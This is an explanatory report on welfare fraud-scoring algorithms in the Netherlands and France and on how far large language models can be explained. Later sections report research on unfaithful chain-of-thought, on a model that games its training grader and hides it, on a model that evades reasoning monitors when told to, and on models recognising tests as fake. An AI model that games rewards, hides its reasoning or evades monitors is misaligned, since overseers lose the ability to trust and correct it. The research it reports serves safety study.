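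The city's own evaluation found that age was the most important variable, with nearly three times the importance of the next. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the youngest people scoring highest. But the training records included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. The model therefore scored people most harshly in the age group it had the least data on, which the weight given to age would not have revealed on its own.

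A ranking of variables can also hide an effect spread over many of them. When the reporters changed every measure of Dutch proficiency from strong to poor, people became 2.22 times as likely to reach the threshold. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language a form of indirect discrimination on grounds of origin. Caseworkers were also less likely to have written comments on matters such as attitude for people with weak Dutch. The name of the comments variable doesn't suggest a link to language, but the missing comments slightly raised the score of an invented migrant worker the reporters tested.

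In the most striking comparison, an invented migrant mother was more than five times as likely to reach the threshold as an invented single Dutch man. The reporters built these profiles from characteristics they already knew would raise or lower the score, so the contrast is extreme and a poor guide to typical recipients. Changing one variable at a time can also produce unlikely profiles, such as someone over 60 with a very young child. The reporters repeated their tests on artificial records and mostly got similar results.

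They could not find out whether the model made more mistakes about women than about men, because the city withheld the outcomes, so they could only report how well it worked overall. According to the city's evaluation, it was 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. About 21% of random checks had found some irregularity, so if the evaluation compared success rates, just under a third of the checks prompted by the model would have found one. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the city's figure is right, though about two in three investigations would still have found nothing.

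Outsiders could not have tested the assurances that Rotterdam and its contractor, Accenture, gave about the model. Accenture promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in a white paper, and a Rotterdam alderman, Richard Moti, told a broadcaster that there was no bias in the input or the output, according to an article from the Pulitzer Center, a journalism funder. The city's code included a script to check whether groups such as women or young people were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed to Braun and colleagues that it had not used the script.

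Rotterdam put its model on hold in 2021, before the journalists obtained it. The Wired and Lighthouse Reports investigation, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, attributes this to external, government-backed auditors, who had found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of the data could bias the results. They had also named fluency in Dutch as a variable that could lead to discrimination. The city says that its own tests found bias too, and that it changed the selection of variables four times before giving up. The Municipality of Rotterdam's *Reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, gives February 2022 as the end date. The journalists' tests later showed the public how large the model's effects had been.

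### The French family benefits score: a simple formula kept secret

The CNAF, the national fund that runs family benefits in France, used a much simpler model, a formula with a weight for each variable. The fund calculates more than 13 million scores every month from data about more than 32 million people, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that is suing to stop the scoring. A high score means the fund has probably paid a household too much. An inspector then decides whether to open a check, which can involve a home visit, questions to neighbours and suspended payments.

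The fund presents the score as a minor tool. Its technical note, CNAF (2026), lists the score as one of three ways local offices pick files, alongside methods such as following up an anomaly or a third-party tip. According to *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles* (2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, the score accounted for less than 1% of the 31.5 million checks in 2024. But 1% of that total would still be 315,000 checks, about 300 times as many as Rotterdam carried out in a year based on its scores.

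French law treats the source code of a government program as an administrative document that anyone can request. La Quadrature du Net's lawyer, Bastien Le Querrec, says in Viva Magazine's interview *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* that the CNAF refused the group's request for its code, arguing that publication would compromise the fight against fraud. In December 2022, the commission that reviews such refusals advised that the CNAF could keep the current version secret but should release the old ones. In 2023, the CNAF handed over the 2011 and 2014 versions, with some criteria blacked out because it still used them.

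The group could then calculate scores for hypothetical households. It found that the score rose as a household showed more signs of hardship, and that the variables included income and the allowance for disabled adults. The group needed no explanation software to learn this, since only the fund's secrecy had made the formula opaque. The commission's compromise made some sense, because an old formula is of limited use to a fraudster, but it also meant that the public could not see the criteria that were still affecting people.

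Fifteen organisations took the fund to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on 15 October 2024. In their brief, they ask the court to annul the fund's refusal to abandon the scoring, citing data protection and discrimination law. A year later the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, sent the court an opinion that supports them. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* quotes the opinion as finding that the score appears to lead to excessive checks on the poorest people, and that there seems to be a presumption of indirect discrimination. This view is preliminary, and the fund can try to rebut it by justifying the difference in treatment. By January 2026 there were 25 claimants, who wanted the court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice and expected a hearing that spring.

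On 15 January 2026 the CNAF published the code and weights of a new model, but the disputed decision dates from 2024, when the fund was using a model from 2018. La Quadrature du Net (2026) asked for the 2018 model on 28 January and had received no answer when it filed further observations with the court in February. The claimants had obtained an internal study of both models by the fund's statistics department, and they say it acknowledges discriminatory effects.

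The published model leaves out nationality, sex and exact address. Its designers also considered but dropped variables for two disability benefits because the link with overpayments was too weak, according to Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là*. Receiving the minimum income benefit (RSA) or the top-up for low-paid workers still raises the score. The fund says these benefits produce more mistakes because it recalculates them every quarter from income that people declare themselves. The campaigners see this as treating poverty as a reason for suspicion.

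The fund's explanation is plausible and partly testable. Since March 2025, the quarterly declarations have come with income already filled in. If people's own declarations were the main source of error, receiving the RSA should now predict overpayments less strongly. The fund has built separate models for the periods before and after the change, so analysts could compare the weight of the RSA in each. According to the October minutes of the fund's ethics committee (CNAF, 2025), the two models will run side by side until March 2027.

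According to the same minutes, a household's risk of landing in the group that the score targets is multiplied by 2.9 if it reports, in each of at least two quarterly declarations, that its income was €150 lower than the form states. The reason given is that such reports are rare and usually wrong. But a claimant whose employer supplied a wrong figure has to send this kind of report to get the right benefit. Both she and the official who checks her claim would want to know that her correction counted against her.

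The best evidence of how the checks fall on different groups is the fund's own statistics for 2024, since the published weights do not show this. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi* reports these statistics, which come from the older model. RSA recipients were 13% of benefit recipients but accounted for 51% of the checks triggered by the score, so they were about seven times as likely as other recipients to face such a check. Single-parent families were 16% of recipients and accounted for 49% of these checks, which made them about five times as likely as other recipients to face one. The two groups overlap, so these ratios do not measure separate effects. The statistics also don't show how many of the checks found an overpayment.

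The CNAF has now published the formula it long said it could not publish safely. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions still relies on a similar argument, so it would be useful to know whether French claimants start to game the formula. This may be hard to tell, because the CNAF changed its model and the declarations at almost the same time.

### France Travail: the names of the variables without the rules

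A newer French system shows how little a list of variables can reveal. France Travail, the public employment service, is testing a model that picks out jobseekers who may not be looking for work hard enough. In July 2026 the campaigners and the investigations unit of Radio France published a document that the service had presented to its AI ethics committee the previous December. According to La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail déploie un outil de profilage algorithmique* (2026), the model is a decision tree that the service built from 60,000 past checks. The service has tried it in two rounds of about 7,000 cases each, all involving people who had left a job by mutual agreement with their employer. If the service extended the model to everyone registered with it, it could classify more than six million people every month.

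The document names 26 variables, including missed appointments, level of education, time since registration, self-employed work and whether the person's CV is on the agency's website. Some of these are already open to objection. A jobseeker without an online CV may be avoiding work, or she may not have a computer. But the campaigners do not have the tree's questions or cut-offs, so they cannot run invented jobseekers through it as they did with the family benefits formula. They do not even know whether a missing CV makes a check more likely. They have asked for the code but doubt they will get it.

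A small decision tree fits on a sheet of paper, so secrecy may be the only obstacle here, as it was with the benefits formula. The court in The Hague had the same problem with SyRI, which the Dutch state called a simple decision tree but would not show to the judges.

France Travail found the most important fault known so far in its own tests. Clubic reports that the first version targeted people on the lowest incomes. France Travail says it corrected this by removing the variable for previous daily wage and rebalancing the incomes of the people selected, which also reduced a bias linked to education. Removing the wage may not have been enough by itself, since education or the type of job someone wants can partly indicate their previous wage. Outsiders can't check the correction because they have neither the rules nor the test results.

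### Readable models in the Netherlands

Amsterdam began with the advantages that Rotterdam and the French campaigners lacked. Its Smart Check model predicted which welfare applications deserved an investigation. Investigators could ask flagged applicants for bank statements, call them to a meeting or visit their homes, but a flag did not lead to automatic rejection. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, whose curves a person can read, and limited it to 15 variables. Lighthouse Reports, which investigated the system with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw in 2025, reported that none of these variables explicitly referred to gender or racial background, but the pilot still showed bias.

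The curves may still have been correct, but a curve that is the same for everyone can raise one group's scores more often, as in the earlier example of young claimants who had recently moved. To find out whether this has happened to women, an analyst has to add gender back into the records and compare the groups. Rotterdam's figures suggest that the result can be hard to predict, since gender alone raised women's scores there while other variables lowered them.

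Another problem is that the city designed the model to replicate the first screening of applications, in which staff decide which ones to investigate. Such a model can reproduce staff judgements very accurately, including the bad ones. Its curves would then show what officials have found suspicious, which may differ from what predicts a mistaken payment.

An older Dutch system was simpler still, with a scoring method that fitted in a spreadsheet. The national employment agency made this fraud scorecard available to municipalities more than two decades ago, and it has since been used to score hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that its variables and weights lacked proper backing. The scorecard was phased out nationally in 2020, but several municipalities went on using separate software with the same scoring method. After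 the reporters contacted them, four said they would stop. Anyone with the spreadsheet could have followed the calculation, but that didn't help recipients as long as nobody asked where the weights came from.

### Faults in the list, in the results and in the policy

The variable names alone revealed that Rotterdam used comments on appearance, that France used a disability allowance, and that an online CV was of doubtful relevance. A lawyer or legislator can object to such variables without any statistics. Publishing the names also takes an agency very little effort and helps fraudsters much less than publishing the weights would. But the names do not show how strongly a variable affects the result or in which direction. Only people who could run the models or read their weights could establish that age had the most influence in Rotterdam or that a corrected declaration raised suspicion in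 France.

Even a complete set of weights doesn't show whether a model is wrong more often about one group than another. Suppose two models each score 1,000 young claimants and 1,000 older ones, and both select twice as many young claimants as older ones.

| | Young claimants | Older claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by either model | 100 | 50 |
| First model: errors found | 50 | 25 |
| First model: needless checks | 50 | 25 |
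| Second model: errors found | 25 | 25 |
| Second model: needless checks | 75 | 25 |

With the first model, half the checks find an error in both groups. With the second, three out of four checks on young claimants are needless. Rotterdam's reporters and the French campaigners could see only the equivalent of the table's first row. Their figures are good evidence of who bears the burden of the checks, but weaker evidence that the models were wrong about those people. Even with the first model, the agency could owe a justification, because young people would face twice as many needless checks.

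Outcome data can also mislead if it comes only from people the agency already suspected. Rotterdam's training records included cases that began with anonymous tips, and others from investigations of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in those records had broken some rule, compared with 21% in the random sample. If officials have looked harder at one group, they will have found more errors there than elsewhere. A model trained on those records will reproduce the difference, and a test that uses the same records will not show that it came from the extra scrutiny.

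Some of the objections concern policy and would remain even if every weight were fair. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue that biased ideas about Rotterdam's claimants predated the algorithm. The French government wants 1.5 million checks on jobseekers in 2027, up from 730,000 in 2025, and a legislator cannot judge from a list of variables whether that target is sensible. The family benefits score is used to find likely overpayments of more than €600 over six months, but a government could use the same inspectors to find families who receive too little. La Quadrature du Net complains that a model turns the choice of whom to check into a technical matter, so nobody has to defend it personally. Publication can counter this to some extent, since the CNAF has now had to explain publicly why the RSA counts.

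The CNAF's ethics committee has discussed whether to target people at all. According to minutes from November (CNAF, 2025), the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to abandon such models, which would mean choosing people at random or justifying the targeting very rigorously. The committee also heard that a court might treat the score as an automated decision if it largely determines the outcome, even when a person is involved. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the SCHUFA case.

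Random checks would find fewer errors per visit than a good model and would send inspectors to many more people who had done nothing wrong, but an agency can use both methods. A modest random sample would give it outcome data that earlier suspicions had not distorted, and running the model on the same people would show how often it would have flagged the honest ones in each group. If about a fifth of cases contain an irregularity, roughly 700 random checks per group would measure that share to within three percentage points at 95% confidence. Comparing two groups would therefore take about 1,400 checks, which is more than Rotterdam's model triggered in a year. For the CNAF, 1,400 checks would be less than half a percent of 315,000.

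## What can be explained when the system is a large language model?

The reporters who tested Rotterdam's model could switch everyone's gender and leave the rest of each record unchanged because gender had its own column. A case file isn't divided into columns like this. Suppose an official has to decide whether to stop a claimant's benefit over missed appointments. The file contains 60 pages of letters, phone notes, medical certificates and earlier decisions, so she asks a language model for a one-page summary. The summary lists three missed appointments and repeats a colleague's note that the claimant was "evasive". Although every sentence in it is true, it leaves out the hospital stay that explains two of the absences, and the official stops the payments.

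The claimant's lawyer wants to know why the summary omits the hospital stay, but most of the variable-level account has no equivalent for a large language model. The agency can list the documents in the file, but any word in them, or the order of the pages, might have affected the summary. An analyst could in principle treat every word as a variable and estimate Shapley values, but 60 pages hold about 20,000 words, and removing one can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "not" is deleted from "did not receive the letter".

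A language model's output is as hard to analyse as its input. An analyst can report that a variable raised a risk score by 0.14 because the score is one number, but a summary is several hundred words, and someone has to decide which aspect of it to measure. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a University of Leeds preprint about policing, point out that a text can mislead through omission or emphasis even when no single element is wrong. If nobody has defined a correct summary, the agency also can't count errors by group. The summary depends on an instruction rather than a threshold, and the official may have typed that instruction herself. "Summarise this file" and "summarise this claimant's failures to attend" will probably produce different summaries.

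Findings may also go out of date quickly. An analysis covers one version of a model, and Relins and Birks argue that nobody can predict from it how further training will change the model's behaviour, or judge how often to repeat the analysis.

An agency can explain part of a decision by narrowing the model's task. It could ask the model ten fixed yes-or-no questions about every file, such as whether a medical certificate covers the missed dates. The answers would then be named variables that staff could check for errors in a sample and combine into a points score. The agency still couldn't explain why the model answered a question wrongly, so Relins and Birks would treat the whole process as a language-model system, even if every later step is simple.

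If the agency wants a free-text summary, it can ask the model to explain its output, examine the network's internal workings, or edit the file and see whether the output changes.

### The model's own reasons

The easiest method is to ask the model to explain its answer. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. This looks like the explanation a lawyer would want. Researchers test whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, by giving the model a reason to change its answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions that reason.

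Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an influential test of this kind in 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes its design and repeats it on a larger scale. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they take it that the hint influenced the model, and they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. There were six kinds of hint:

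- an expert's opinion;
- the model's own supposed earlier answer;
- a visual pattern in the options;
- an answer hidden in the question's metadata;
- a clue about how the grading software works;
- an answer that someone had obtained improperly.

When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. The chains of thought that left it out tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation does not necessarily show how the model reached its answer.

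Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The share of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a similar test in which R1 scored 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. That training evidently helps, but the figures for R1 vary widely across the three studies.

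The figure also depends on how faithfulness is measured. Young's main method, which used another language model as the judge, rated 69.7% of cases faithful. A second method, which looked for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, rated 82.6% of the same cases faithful. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. An agency buying a model certified as 90% faithful would need to ask how the certifier had measured it.

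Some influences appeared in the reasoning much less often than others. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints based on improperly obtained answers, 53.9% of those based on an expert's opinion and only 35.5% of those based on their own supposed earlier answer. The colleague's note in the official's case file that the claimant was "evasive" most resembles the expert's opinion. The 53.9% can't be applied to case files because the models were answering exam questions, but a claimant would want to know about the influence of an earlier official's opinion.

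In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an agency that keeps only the final answer may lose the only text that mentions what influenced the answer.

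*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on standard questions without planted hints, which are artificial and might make models less faithful than they would otherwise be. One sign of unfaithful reasoning it describes is a model giving the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supporting it with different reasoning each time. Models trained specially for reasoning were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

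The most favourable evidence comes from a different kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short profiles of people, such as heart patients or employees who might resign, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Five other language models then tried to predict the first model's judgement on a similar profile that differed in one or two facts, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

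gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about how the model works and is not merely a plausible guess.

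But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next judgement wrong. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, although its first explanation had implied that the victims' sex was irrelevant.

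That case seems to be unusual. When the models estimated people's incomes, changing the education level made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts, not that they are hiding prejudice. But the profiles were a few lines long and the predictors were machines, so the gain could be quite different for an official reading about a 60-page file.

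An auditor can therefore use stated reasons as leads. If the chain of thought includes the claimant's nationality as a reason to find her less credible, the auditor has found something serious to investigate, but the auditor learns very little if nationality isn't mentioned.

### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful for monitoring, as long as bad behaviour usually leaves some trace in it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor in this way than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information.

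These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. The findings are therefore evidence of what Astra can do when told to, but only weak evidence of how it summarises a benefits file. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

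Another change may matter more for everyday government work. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical documentation as saying that the set of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". If a model summarises a file without writing out its reasoning, an auditor has no reasoning to read. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it set. They feared that other companies would take its design further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps.

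Developers other than OpenAI have also reported difficulties. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, although the reasoning remained legible, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. The evidence is mixed, since Anthropic's own tests also found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models.

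Outsiders can't easily compare these reports, because each developer uses its own tests. Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful. First, the model may reach an answer and then produce reasons for it, which researchers can detect by planting hints. Second, the text may help the model reach its answer without describing how, which researchers can investigate by altering the text and checking whether the answers get worse. Third, the exact wording may carry hidden information, in which case paraphrasing the text would reduce performance. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of this third kind in Astra. No leading developer reports results for all three tests.

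Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders, including governments, access to the raw chain of thought. Developers have reason to hesitate, since competitors could train their own models on it. A welfare office that buys an ordinary licence should therefore check whether it will receive the raw chain of thought, a summary or nothing.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the computations inside a neural network, so they don't have to rely on what the model writes. As a language model reads a file, it represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. People can rarely interpret an individual number. The same one may be high for legal language, French and lists of dates, apparently because the network has to represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list.

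A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites such a list in a more readable form. It first converts the original list x into a much longer list f, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts the weights W and V and the constants b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many entries at once, with λ setting the weight of the second penalty. The software therefore has to describe each fragment with a handful of entries, many of which correspond to something recognisable. Researchers work out what an entry means by reading the passages where it is most active, then give it a label such as "hospital" or "dishonesty". They call these entries features, but the entries are concepts inside the network, unlike the named inputs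 of a benefits model.

With this tool, an auditor might learn that a concept labelled "dishonesty" became active when the model read the word "evasive", but she would not know whether this activation affected the summary. The label is also someone's interpretation and could be wrong.

An attribution graph is meant to show how the concepts affect one another and the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the method.

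The researchers first trained a replacement for part of the model. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces what groups of the model's neurons compute instead of copying a list of numbers. It had 30 million possible concepts. They then ran a short text through both the model and the replacement. Where the two differed, the researchers added an error term, which kept the results accurate but left the difference unexplained. They also copied the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them.

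Next, the software calculated how strongly each active concept contributed to the others and to the next word, and discarded the weak connections. The researchers then grouped related concepts by hand and drew a diagram. Since the diagram describes the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis about the real one. They tested it by suppressing a group of concepts in the real model and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

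One of their texts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together leading to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" concepts, the model named other state capitals, and when they replaced "Texas" with "California", it answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked out the state first, although the graph also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

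The method can also expose a false explanation. In one case, the researchers gave the model a target answer and found that it worked backwards, making up an intermediate step in its written reasoning to reach that answer.

In another experiment, researchers studied a model that had learned to exploit known quirks in how its training was graded, and to conceal this. One quirk was a preference for poems that ended with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing concepts related to these quirks cut the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. This comes close to what an auditor would want to do with a suspect model. But the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, and an auditor usually wouldn't know what to look for.

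Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight into how the model handled about a quarter of the texts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and even these explained only a small fraction of what the model did.

The official's summary would be much harder to explain. A graph explains one word or part of a word, so a 400-word summary would need hundreds of graphs, each covering 60 pages of input. The lawyer is also asking about an omission, so an auditor would have to pick a place where the hospital stay could have appeared and ask why the model wrote something else there. She might be able to test a narrow suspicion, such as whether the word "evasive" influenced one sentence, but she could not certify the summary as a whole.

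A newer technique is cheaper and gives a rougher picture. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. They took a middle layer of the network and calculated how a small change to its numbers would affect the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to get a single table, J, for each layer. To read the middle layer's numbers h, they multiply them by J and apply the model's own final step, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score:

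scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for converting them into words, and softmax turns the results into proportions. The highest-scoring words roughly describe what the model is processing at that point. When the model read code containing a bug, the words showed that it had registered the bug. In tests of how models behave under pressure, words such as "fake" and "fictional" showed that a model had recognised the situation as a test, even when its written output didn't mention this. In a model that other training had made prone to writing malicious code, the highest-scoring words included "secretly" and "trick".

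Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, starts from the difference between thoughts people can describe and the processing they never notice. Its title refers to a theory about human consciousness, but the paper takes no position on whether a model experiences anything.

The method would appeal to an auditor mainly because it needs only one multiplication per layer and no extra training of the model. An auditor could run it on thousands of files and flag those where words such as "fraud" or "foreign" score highly while the model is reading, so that reviewers could look at them first.

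The auditor could not treat an unflagged file as safe. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and it doesn't show how they relate to one another. If "landlord", "claimant" and "lying" all score highly, she can't tell who the model represents as lying. Readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Routine processing can also bypass these representations, and summarising a letter may well be routine for a large model. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the method is sufficient for monitoring.

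Both techniques need the model's weights or the developer's cooperation. Relins and Birks point out that an organisation using a commercial model through the supplier's API has no access to its internal representations. An agency that runs a downloadable model on its own computers could try the techniques itself if it could find staff with the right skills.

### Changing one fact in the file

An agency can test a language model without access to the underlying network. The agency takes a real file, changes one fact, runs both versions many times and compares the summaries. The reporters tested the effect of gender in Rotterdam in a similar way, but a language model requires repeated runs because its output varies even when the file stays the same.

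Suppose the claimant was born abroad and her lawyer suspects that this affected the summary. The agency makes a copy of the file that gives her birthplace as Britain and produces 200 summaries of each version. Staff who don't know which version a summary came from record whether it mentions the hospital stay. These results are invented:

| Birthplace in the file | Mentions hospital stay | Leaves it out |
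|---|---|---|
| Abroad (original) | 148 (74%) | 52 (26%) |
| Britain (changed) | 172 (86%) | 28 (14%) |

The difference is 12 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.74 × 0.26 / 200 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 200) ≈ 0.04

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 20 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 20 summaries of each version, the margin would have been about 25 points either way, and the agency could have concluded nothing. If it had run each version once, the two summaries would have matched on this point about two times in three. About one time in ten, only the summary of the original file would have mentioned the stay, which would suggest the opposite of the truth.

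This is evidence that the birthplace affects the summary, whatever reasons the model gives, but it doesn't show how. It also doesn't show whether the birthplace caused the omission in this claimant's case. The model leaves out the hospital stay in 26 of every 100 summaries of her file, and in 14 of every 100 when the file says she was born in Britain. Nearly half the omissions are therefore above the rate for a British-born claimant, but nobody can tell whether hers was one of them. With the boosted trees or regressions described earlier, the agency could have given her a definite answer by rerunning her case once with the birthplace changed.

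The result depends on what the agency counts. Relins and Birks worry about differences in tone, for example when a model describes one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". A test that checks only for the hospital stay would miss this. If the agency checks 20 aspects of the summaries instead, it should expect one of them to show a "significant" difference by chance at the usual 5% level, so it has to choose its main measure in advance or confirm a surprising result with new summaries. It could use another language model to do the counting, but Young's two scoring methods gave results 13 points apart on the same cases, so staff should check a sample by hand.

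Changing a single fact can be hard because it may appear in several places. The claimant's birthplace, for example, may also be in her passport details, her reference letters and the notes of a call with an interpreter. Changing only the form makes the file contradictory, but if the agency changes everything, it can no longer tell whether the birthplace or the interpreter made the difference. Mayne and colleagues avoided implausible combinations by comparing real records that differed in at most two facts, which is easy with profiles of a few lines but rarely possible with whole case files.

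A test on one file is also weak evidence about other files. To learn whether birthplace generally affects the summaries, the agency would have to repeat the test on a varied sample of files. It would have to test the sample again whenever the supplier changed the model, but it could reuse the altered files and the list of things to count.

### Fluent reasons, from models and from people

Relins and Birks think language models make explanation worse in one respect, because they create an illusion of explainability. A careful official who gets a risk score without reasons knows the reasons are missing, but a language model can produce a justification for every output. A police officer who reads its risk summary of a suspect has no way to tell whether the stated grounds are the ones that led to the assessment.

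They also doubt that human review can fix this. The official has to read the file to notice that the summary omits the hospital stay, and then she doesn't need the summary. They recommend that police forces stop using general-purpose models operationally until researchers develop ways to test them on specific police tasks.

Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, and has not yet been peer reviewed. It is persuasive about omissions, which a reader of the summary alone can't see. It is less persuasive about errors in what the summary does include, because an official can check each statement in a few minutes if the summary has page references. The paper is right to call the model's reasons unreliable, but it goes too far if it implies that they contain no information. Mayne and colleagues found that such reasons do contain information, although they also found some that were seriously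 misleading.

The usual reply is that people can't fully explain their decisions either. In *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), the law firm Debevoise argues that a loan officer who refuses a mortgage probably doesn't know how much her general view of the economy influenced her, and that American law requires her to give only her main reasons. The firm distinguishes five things that one might explain: the process, the design of the model, the data, the model's inner workings and the main reasons for the result. It concludes that for most decisions involving generative AI, organisations can already explain about as much as they could for a human decision.

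In the benefits case, the agency can tell the lawyer which model and version it used, what the official typed, which documents the model received and whether anyone opened the file afterwards. That would answer several of her questions without any interpretability research.

The weak point in Debevoise's comparison of a job-screening tool with a human recruiter is the assumption that the tool could name the two factors that counted most. It is disputed whether a language model can do that reliably, and the same article says that if someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, its explanation "almost certainly won't be accurate". The firm also advises companies on their use of AI, and it supports its view of human decisions with examples instead of psychological research. Its general point about people is still reasonable, so nobody should expect a model to meet a standard of perfect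 self-knowledge that no official could meet.

A model is in one way easier to investigate than an official. The agency can give it the same file 400 times, changing only the birthplace, and no run affects the next. An official who has read a file once can't read it again as if for the first time. Researchers can send matched files to many officials, but this shows how officials behave on average, not why a particular official made her decision.

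A tribunal can show an official the hospital certificate and ask why she ignored it. If she replies that the summary didn't mention it, she has shown that she stopped the payments without reading the file. That gives the tribunal a reason to overturn the decision, even if it learns nothing about the model.

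## How far does explainability research trail model development?

Developers compare their models on shared tests, so it is fairly easy to track how fast the models improve. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the university's institute for human-centred AI, found that the standardised data needed to track explainability over time does not exist. Anyone who claims that explainability lags therefore has to choose a measure. The options are the dates when models and explanation methods came into use, the most capable models that researchers have interpreted, the number of papers, and the forecasts of people in the field. The results differ by measure, and each also depends on whether the model has named variables.

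### When governments could have explained their models

Governments rarely announce when they first use a type of model. The dates of use below come from documented cases, and earlier uses may exist.

| Type of model | Early government use | When someone could explain a single result |
|---|---|---|
| Formula or points score | French family benefits score, by 2011 | At once, by reading the formula |
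| Boosted trees | Rotterdam's welfare model, 2017 | LIME from 2016, SHAP from 2017 |
| Large language model | 32 generative uses at US federal agencies, 2023 | From 2025, but only for a word or so of output |

Explanation methods for boosted trees arrived slightly before Rotterdam's model. This fits the history in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science*, for which CNIL, the French data protection authority, studied research papers. CNIL found that use of terms such as "explainable AI" grew suddenly from 2016, around the launch of DARPA's programme and just as neural networks were displacing older methods based on explicit rules.

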